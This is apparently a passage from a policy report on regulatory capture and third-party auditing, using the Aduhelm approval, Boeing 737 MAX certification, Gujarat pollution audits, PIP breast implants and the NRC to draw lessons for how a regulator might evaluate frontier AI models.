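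The two studies can be reconciled because Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another. A lawyer could be tough in general and still go easy on one favoured firm. The incentives also differ, since a trial lawyer can impress employers by winning in public, while an examiner's refusals mostly irritate the firms that receive them.

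Premarket approval looks more like patent examination, since a company asks an official for permission and benefits directly if it is granted. Drug approval has some protection against capture that patent examination lacks, because several specialists assess each application and a harmful drug may attract publicity. At the patent office, supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny. An AI regulator that left each model to one or two evaluators would be at greater risk of capture.

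Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that responding with a long ban on industry jobs could discourage talented people from joining the agency. The prospect of a better job may also make staff work harder.

### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 after an independent committee found they were unlikely to succeed. The company then reanalysed the data and argued that one of the trials had shown a benefit.

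*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. In June 2019, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the Aduhelm data together. Over the following year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, and the FDA kept no official record of at least 66 of them. In September 2019, an FDA statistician concluded that the data did not amount to substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, the agency stopped inviting its statisticians to the joint meetings.

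The FDA usually gives an advisory committee its own assessment and lets the company submit a separate one. For aducanumab, the agency and Biogen wrote a single document. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments, and FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the FDA had written into Biogen's section. The FDA's statisticians received the draft only two or three days before their comments were due.

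None of the committee's 11 members recommended approval when they met in November 2020. In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts was also unfavourable. Within three weeks, officials switched to the accelerated route, which let them approve the drug because it reduced plaque. They did not put this option to either group. Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the outside advisers in November that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The FDA approved the drug on June 7, over the objection of its head of biostatistics, and three of the outside advisers resigned.

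Officials had a case for approval. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, and the FDA said data on two similar drugs, some of it published after the November meeting, linked reductions in plaque to a benefit for patients. Later results were mixed. Biogen and its partner Eisai announced in 2022 that one of those drugs, lecanemab, had slowed patients' decline in a large trial, but a Roche drug that also targeted amyloid failed in two trials.

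In an internal review, the FDA found its frequent contact with Biogen appropriate but criticised the joint document because the agency's own experts disagreed. After the congressional findings came out, Fortune (2022) quoted the FDA as saying it was "the agency's job to frequently interact with companies".

The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The law's requirement of substantial evidence defines the public interest fairly specifically, and Biogen, which estimated peak sales of up to $18 billion a year, planned a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". It is less clear that Biogen's efforts caused the approval. Dunn thought early on that one trial might be "a home run", and FDA officials themselves suggested a label covering all Alzheimer's patients, even though the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. Some Biogen managers worried that such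 a broad label would damage the company's credibility. One approval also can't show the repeated pattern that the definition requires.

The officials seem more likely to have come to share Biogen's view of the data than to have expected a reward. If so, section 208 would have made little difference, because it doesn't restrict how closely an official works with a company. The congressional staff recommended keeping records of all substantive contacts and setting rules for joint documents. An AI regulator could do both at little expense, and could also guarantee that its outside advisers receive a written assessment from its internal critics.

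Better records would not have forced the FDA to follow the advice it received. In April 2022 Medicare, the government insurer for most older Americans, limited the effect of the FDA's decision by covering the drug only for patients in approved studies. By early May Biogen was dismantling most of its sales operation. Users of an AI model don't usually need a public insurer to pay for it, so a mistaken approval might not face a second check of this kind.

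### Excluding conflicts without losing expertise

A regulator that excluded every adviser with a financial tie would often lose the people it needs, because companies seek out the leading researchers in a field to run trials and give advice. According to the Searle Civil Justice Institute, the head of the FDA's drug centre said the 2007 restrictions had made it hard to fill vacancies with people who understood highly technical drug science. Congress relaxed the rules in 2012.

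Excluding advisers with conflicts of interest may not make a committee more sceptical. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the 2007 law sharply reduced advisers' average expertise and unintentionally increased votes for approval. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, estimate that advisers with industry ties are more inclined to vote for a drug and better at judging drugs, and that removing the ties would change votes only slightly.

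These findings count against a blanket ban, but they don't show that conflicts are unavoidable. Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of the 16 committees they studied kept conflict rates at or below 20 percent. Pham-Kanter's results also suggest a narrower rule that would exclude people with ties only to the applicant, particularly members of its advisory boards, but accept some people with ties across the industry.

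That rule would be harder to apply to frontier AI. So few companies build the models that an expert who has worked on one may well have ties to a single developer, and may still own its shares. The regulator could let such experts explain the technology and answer questions but not vote. The FDA has done something similar. It recused one committee member for inventing a competing product, but he spoke at the meeting's public session after disclosing his conflict.

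## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification done by the manufacturer's employees

The FDA decides on each drug itself, even if some of its advisers have ties to industry. The FAA delegates more, letting aircraft manufacturers' employees make many of the safety findings it needs before approving a design. Boeing employees did most of this work for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

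### How delegation works

To certify a new aircraft design, the FAA needs a long series of findings that parts of the design comply with particular federal safety rules. The law lets the FAA delegate these findings to qualified people outside government, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years.

The FAA delegates certification work because it has limited staff and a manufacturer's engineers know their own aircraft best. It has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

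The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and stay in regular contact with them. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that lets an experienced company appoint and manage a unit of its own employees. Members of Boeing's unit acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. To save the FAA's experts time, Boeing managers filtered the questions that reached the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that unit members first had to try to resolve a problem inside Boeing and could contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of its documented methods.

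The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the new or safety-critical ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and covered five families of Boeing aircraft.

Delegating this much was common. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The delegated share alone therefore can't explain what went wrong with the 737 MAX.

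### How Boeing changed the flight-control software

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines and their new position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

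The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. Boeing relied on the pilots to correct this and assumed they would react within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and called the result "catastrophic".

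In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with the plan. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The discount would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on Southwest's 200 firm orders.

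Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. In March 2016, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

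Boeing did not update its safety assessment when the software requirements changed. It had analysed failures using Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing considered high speeds the critical case. It also assumed repeated activations of the software would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft each time.

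The FAA was poorly placed to question this reasoning. It received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design, while the details and important assumptions stayed in internal Boeing documents. The agency had kept the review of some MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing.

Some of the employees acting for the FAA saw problems. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, another concern came up about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but Boeing colleagues discounted it and nobody told the FAA. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second simulator test, and none reported it.

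Boeing employees who acted for the FAA may have worried about their jobs. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, and 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", while 29 percent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey doesn't show that pressure silenced anyone over MCAS, but Boeing knew about the pressure four months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

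### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, realised that the crew could cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to maintenance staff but didn't mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

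In November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved without their command, but it let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

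### Capture, lack of expertise or concealment?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". It also described an understaffed regulator and a company that hid information. Any one of these problems alone could cause an approver to fail, and each needs a different remedy.

The evidence for concealment is the most direct. Boeing played down the novelty of MCAS and withheld the simulator result. Before the first crash, it also delivered about 200 aircraft without telling airlines that, on most of them, the alert warning pilots of a disagreement between the two sensors did not work. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017, and one of its employees, acting for the FAA, had agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

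However, no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, and the committee accepts that not all of the employees' omissions broke FAA rules. Punishing dishonesty would therefore not have been enough, and the FAA also needed a rule specifying what Boeing had to disclose.

A lack of expertise helps explain why the FAA did not find the problem itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some FAA engineers had little experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft, and that the agency employed very few specialists in how pilots interact with automated systems. In February 2021, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not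 fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The international team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If this judgement, made with hindsight, is right, the FAA's engineers were willing to challenge Boeing but lacked the information to do so. That makes regulatory capture a less convincing explanation for the approval of MCAS itself.

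Other decisions are better evidence of capture. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56 percent of employees in the FAA's certification service said that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

Industry also helped shape the delegation system. After Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on its certification process, an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme co-chaired the committee that made recommendations. The FAA responded in part by expanding delegation. This would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture if Boeing had pushed for the expansion, it had harmed the public, and the FAA would not have made it otherwise. The House report doesn't establish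 all of this, and Congress had ordered the cooperation. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the House committee called the report "partisan".

Concealment and weak oversight are therefore enough to explain how MCAS passed certification. Regulatory capture may explain why the FAA depended so heavily on Boeing, though the evidence for that is less complete.

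### The 2020 law and the powers the FAA returned

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It addresses each of the three problems to some extent:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve new members of a company's delegated unit and assign its own safety staff to advise them.
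- Company managers may not interfere with unit members' work for the FAA.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), urged the FAA to implement the law without delay. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general warned in a report that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification guidance and processes (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

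Congress later relaxed a part of the 2020 law that would have stopped the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 if they lacked a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings by urgency. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner without such a system, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. In December 2022, Congress exempted the 737 MAX models not yet certified, on condition that the fleet received other safety improvements. The FAA certified one of those models, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which brought the requirements for those improvements into effect (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

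The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated. It requires a final safety check of each aircraft that leaves the factory, in addition to approving the design. It took over these checks from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two groups reached similar findings and that the FAA returned full responsibility to Boeing in July 2026. The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

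Alternating the inspections was a sensible test because it let the FAA compare Boeing's findings with its own before giving up control. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may have been more careful than usual. Checking finished aircraft is also different from judging a new design. An inspector who confirmed that every 737 MAX matched its approved design would not have caught the flaw in MCAS.

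The FAA has eased its limit on production as well. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, it capped 737 MAX output at 38 a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the cap to 47. Funk reports that FAA inspectors will still oversee Boeing's factories and can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

### The case for delegation

Flying became extremely safe during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. Worldwide, about one airliner flight in every 2.5 to 3 million ended in a fatal crash over the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019. The review team noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe if the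 regulator stays closely involved.

This safety record makes it hard to argue that delegation always fails, but it can't show that delegation made flying safer. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and no comparable country shows what would have happened without delegation. Both 737 MAX crashes happened abroad, so they don't appear in the American figures. The House committee argued that the good record had also made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

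Ending delegation would require the FAA to hire many more engineers, mostly from the industry it regulates, or let new aircraft wait much longer for approval. A smaller reform would let the FAA keep delegating routine work but require its own staff to review anything new or safety-critical. The FAA already had that policy when it certified the 737 MAX, but it lacked the staff and information to follow it.

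### If an AI regulator relied on developers' tests

Amodei has proposed regulating AI the way the FAA regulates aircraft, although he would have third parties test the models. A small AI regulator might still rely on developers' tests, because the developers have the staff and computers to run them and know their models best. The regulator could then repeat several of the mistakes made with MCAS.

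If a developer submitted only a summary of its test results, officials could not see how hard the testers had tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, or which results they had left out. The FAA had the same difficulty when Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots in internal documents. An AI regulator would need access to the full test records, including failed and abandoned tests.

The developer might also change the model after testing it. Further training can give a model new abilities, and access to new tools can let it do more damage with the abilities it already has. The regulator could approve only the version the developer tested, and require new tests after any change that might make it more dangerous. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to reassess MCAS after it extended the software to low speeds.

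Finally, the employees who run the tests would work for managers who want to release the model on time. The regulator could give them a confidential way to report concerns without going through those managers. It could also repeat some of the tests itself, without telling the developer in advance which ones.

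## Auditors paid by the firms they check: Gujarat factories and French breast implants

An AI regulator could require tests by an outside organisation instead of relying on developers' employees. But testers chosen and paid by a developer may fear losing its business if they report bad results. Economists have measured how this conflict of interest affected pollution auditors in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, and tested a way to reduce it.

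### Gujarat's pollution audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and reported it to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

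*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant scientific degrees, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant representatives all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

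### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
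- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

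Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of plants from each group to check how truthful the auditors were. They took independent readings of the same pollutants at the same points as the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers also surveyed pollution at 408 of the plants.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting came from readings of particles in the plants' boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the table shows the share of readings just below it, between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

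| Audit system | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Re-checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit. The re-checks found that 59 percent did.

Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors had made up readings, because the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the re-checks did not. The re-checks would have clustered there too if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required. The same would be true if the industry had persuaded officials to set a limit that most plants could just meet, which would be a form of regulatory capture.

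The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who didn't want to pay for a measurement could write down a number slightly below the limit, even for a plant that would have passed easily. The old system therefore encouraged auditors to cut costs as well as to report favourable results. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

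### Effects of the reform

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so better firms joining the reform can't explain the improvement.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, reports a 28 percent fall in air and water pollutants, but the fall in air pollution alone was small and could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also made the average reduction look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank by a third to a half.

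Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was only slightly over the limit.

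### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't fully show how much each part of the reform mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

There is some evidence on two parts of the reform, pay for accuracy and re-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but stayed flat in the other group. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. At plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a re-check, which suggests that the risk of getting caught mattered. The study does not separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment.

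Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If nobody checked the work, auditors could keep a higher fee without taking more measurements. A regulator that copied only the central payment would have no good reason to expect an 80 percent fall in false reports.

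The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks for the state's audit scheme in 2012, and the changes took effect in 2015. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who checks a plant, but it doesn't report whether the audits have stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

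### How private companies approve medical devices in Europe

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, which decided what to do. In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies decide whether many medical devices can go on sale. National governments designate them, but the manufacturer picks one and pays it.

Breast implants have been in the highest risk class since 2003. Under the rules at the time, the manufacturer usually submitted a file describing the design and let the notified body audit its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking the product. If both were satisfactory, the notified body issued certificates that let the manufacturer put the CE mark on the implants and sell them throughout the EU. The notified body then had to inspect the manufacturer periodically. It could make unannounced visits but did not have to.

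### What TÜV Rheinland missed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in March 2004. But PIP had fraudulently started using an unapproved silicone gel in October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland kept renewing its approval until French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants. Health authorities recommended removing them because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

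TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, which relied on facts from a German case. According to the same judgment, TÜV Rheinland never ordered an inspection of the implants or inspected PIP's business records. But the French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department.

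PIP's purchasing records contained an obvious warning. In 2004 the company bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. The company deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel. Staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so the French courts concluded that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud.

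TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that PIP systematically concealed the evidence and that a notified body's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. Its lawyers also argued that auditors could have found the shortfall only by separating one gel from seven others from the same supplier and comparing purchases with stocks and production. That defence would be reasonable for a small shortfall, but it is less convincing for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel.

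### Did the payment cause the failure?

TÜV Rheinland's French sister company supplied auditors for most of the inspections. In a second judgment, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld findings that these auditors had played down the problems they saw and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The sister company had done business with PIP since 1997, had grown closer to it over time, and set the fee that PIP paid the notified body.

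This looks like the conflict of interest in Gujarat, but the case is stronger evidence for surprise inspections than for central payment. PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, and the law did not generally require surprise visits. One case can't show whether a certifier paid differently would have caught the fraud. Even one with no financial interest in keeping PIP as a client might have missed it if it had announced every visit.

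### Holding the certifier liable

A certifier that may have to compensate victims has a reason to be strict with its clients, but establishing liability can take a long time. In the PIP litigation, a commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015.

In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also held that their work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim damages.

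France's highest court then overturned the 2015 decision because auditors who said they had checked the raw material records should have investigated further, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In February 2021 an appeal court ruled for 13,456 women in two related cases and confirmed provisional payments of 3,000 euros each, or about 40 million euros in total, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court rejected claims from another 6,205 women because their documents did not show that they had the implant model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

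The Cour de cassation upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability in May 2023, more than 13 years after the fraud came to light, but sent some questions about damages back to a lower court. The threat of such a late judgment may do little to make a certifier more careful. Liability would also only weakly deter a small AI evaluator, which could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a major disaster.

### The 2017 device regulation

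*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules. The 2017 regulation required notified bodies to inspect manufacturers at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, they also had to check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matched the number of finished products, a check that would have revealed PIP's missing gel.

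The regulation still let manufacturers choose their notified body, so certifiers had to keep competing for the business of the companies they inspected. Commenting on the 2023 judgments, the French medical journal Prescrire considered the CE mark insufficient protection for patients and expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect.

### Credit ratings before and after companies paid

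Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already done so, which allowed a useful comparison between the two agencies.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose to Moody's level, but only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer was likely to pay high fees or had weaker credit.

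That pattern suggests the fees influenced the ratings. However, a higher rating is not always less accurate, and companies that pay an agency may also give it more private information.

Having investors pay for credit ratings again would not guarantee neutral ratings either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors may favour the positions those investors already hold. This is a reason to be wary of letting an AI developer's rivals or critics pay for its evaluation. A fixed fee from a common pool gives the evaluator less reason to prefer either result.

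### Assigning and paying AI evaluators

The strongest lesson for AI is that developers should not choose their evaluators or control what the evaluators are paid. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license private evaluators, and any such system has to settle who selects and pays them. Developers could pay into a pool run by the regulator, which would assign evaluators by lottery and pay them enough to do the work properly. The lottery would also limit political control, because officials could not pick a hostile evaluator for a company they disliked.

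Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If only four were qualified and two had consulted for the developer, the regulator would be choosing at random between the other two. Each evaluator would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn, so an AI regulator might keep the same evaluator for two or three years before drawing again. The regulator would have to weigh the time saved against the risk that the evaluator would grow too close to the developer, as PIP's auditors did to PIP.

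AI developers also control access to what evaluators need to examine. A Gujarat auditor could take a sample from a chimney, but an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide the model, enough computing power and often a version without the usual safeguards. A developer with no control over the fee could still make a strict evaluator's work difficult. The law would therefore have to specify what access evaluators get and how quickly.

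Even if the approval covered only the version tested, a developer could secretly release a different one, much as PIP sold implants that did not match the approved design. The regulator could check for this by repeating some of the tests through an ordinary customer account after release, though customers can't see everything that an evaluator with full access can.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy for AI. Two technicians who measure the same smoke should get similar numbers, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon because one of them tried harder to get dangerous answers out of it. If the regulator paid evaluators for agreeing, they might stick to a few predictable tests, and if it paid them for each danger they found, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

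The regulator could still catch some bad work by rerunning a random sample of the recorded tests to find invented or missing results, and by asking a second evaluator to look for dangers the first one missed. It would be less able to detect bias from the overall pattern of results, because developers release only a handful of frontier models each year, whereas the Gujarat researchers had thousands of readings from hundreds of plants.

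## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: slow licensing and presidential control

A company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a nuclear power reactor in the United States. Congress set up the commission in 1975 to separate safety decisions from the promotion of nuclear power, and limited the president's power to dismiss its members. Critics have accused the NRC both of being too lenient with the industry and of holding it back. In 2025 and 2026, the White House took control of much of the commission's work, and the Supreme Court undermined its members' protection from dismissal.

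### How the commission licenses a reactor

A reactor developer can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or for a single licence that covers both. The application describes the design, the site and what would happen in an accident. NRC engineers question the developer and write a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, gives the commissioners a second opinion. Local residents and others with a stake in the outcome can raise specific objections at a hearing.

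The Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to find that a reactor will give the public "adequate protection", a phrase the Act does not define. The developer has to supply the evidence. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider them when it decides whether to require more than that.

Five commissioners head the agency. The president nominates them for staggered five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

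Congress sets the NRC's budget each year, and the industry repays most of it through hourly charges for reviews and annual fees on licence holders.

### Too lenient or too cautious?

The best evidence of leniency comes from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the staff let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant.

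The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was largely due to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that staff had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before they would close a plant, even though FirstEnergy had to prove its reactor safe before opening it. The NRC's chairman disputed the findings. FirstEnergy accepted in 2006 that its employees had knowingly given the commission false information, so concealment explains part of the failure, as it does with the 737 MAX.

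President Trump made the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too cautious, in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since then, and only two of those have started commercial operation. In the order, Trump accuses the commission of guarding against "the most remote risks" without considering the harm this caution does, and notes that other sources of power also carry risks, such as pollution. Critics of slow drug approval similarly argue that delay harms people whose suffering goes unnoticed.

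Those reactor counts don't show that licensing was the obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites, and utilities finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Vogtle licence took about four years, while construction ended about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames competition from cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. The NRC may still bear some responsibility, because its rules can make construction more expensive, especially if it demands design changes after work has begun.

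Small companies with new designs have a stronger complaint. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing the application for its first small reactor, and the NRC's technical review took about three and a half years, ending in 2020. Few start-ups could afford that. But the commission approved a more powerful version in under two years, and it did so just after Trump signed his order, so most of the improvement predated the order. Approval also didn't guarantee that a reactor would be built. NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project in 2023 after the expected price of its electricity rose sharply.

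The order also suggests that hourly charges reward the NRC for slow reviews. That incentive is probably weak, because Congress sets the budget and extra hours mostly change which companies pay for it.

### A new mission and new deadlines

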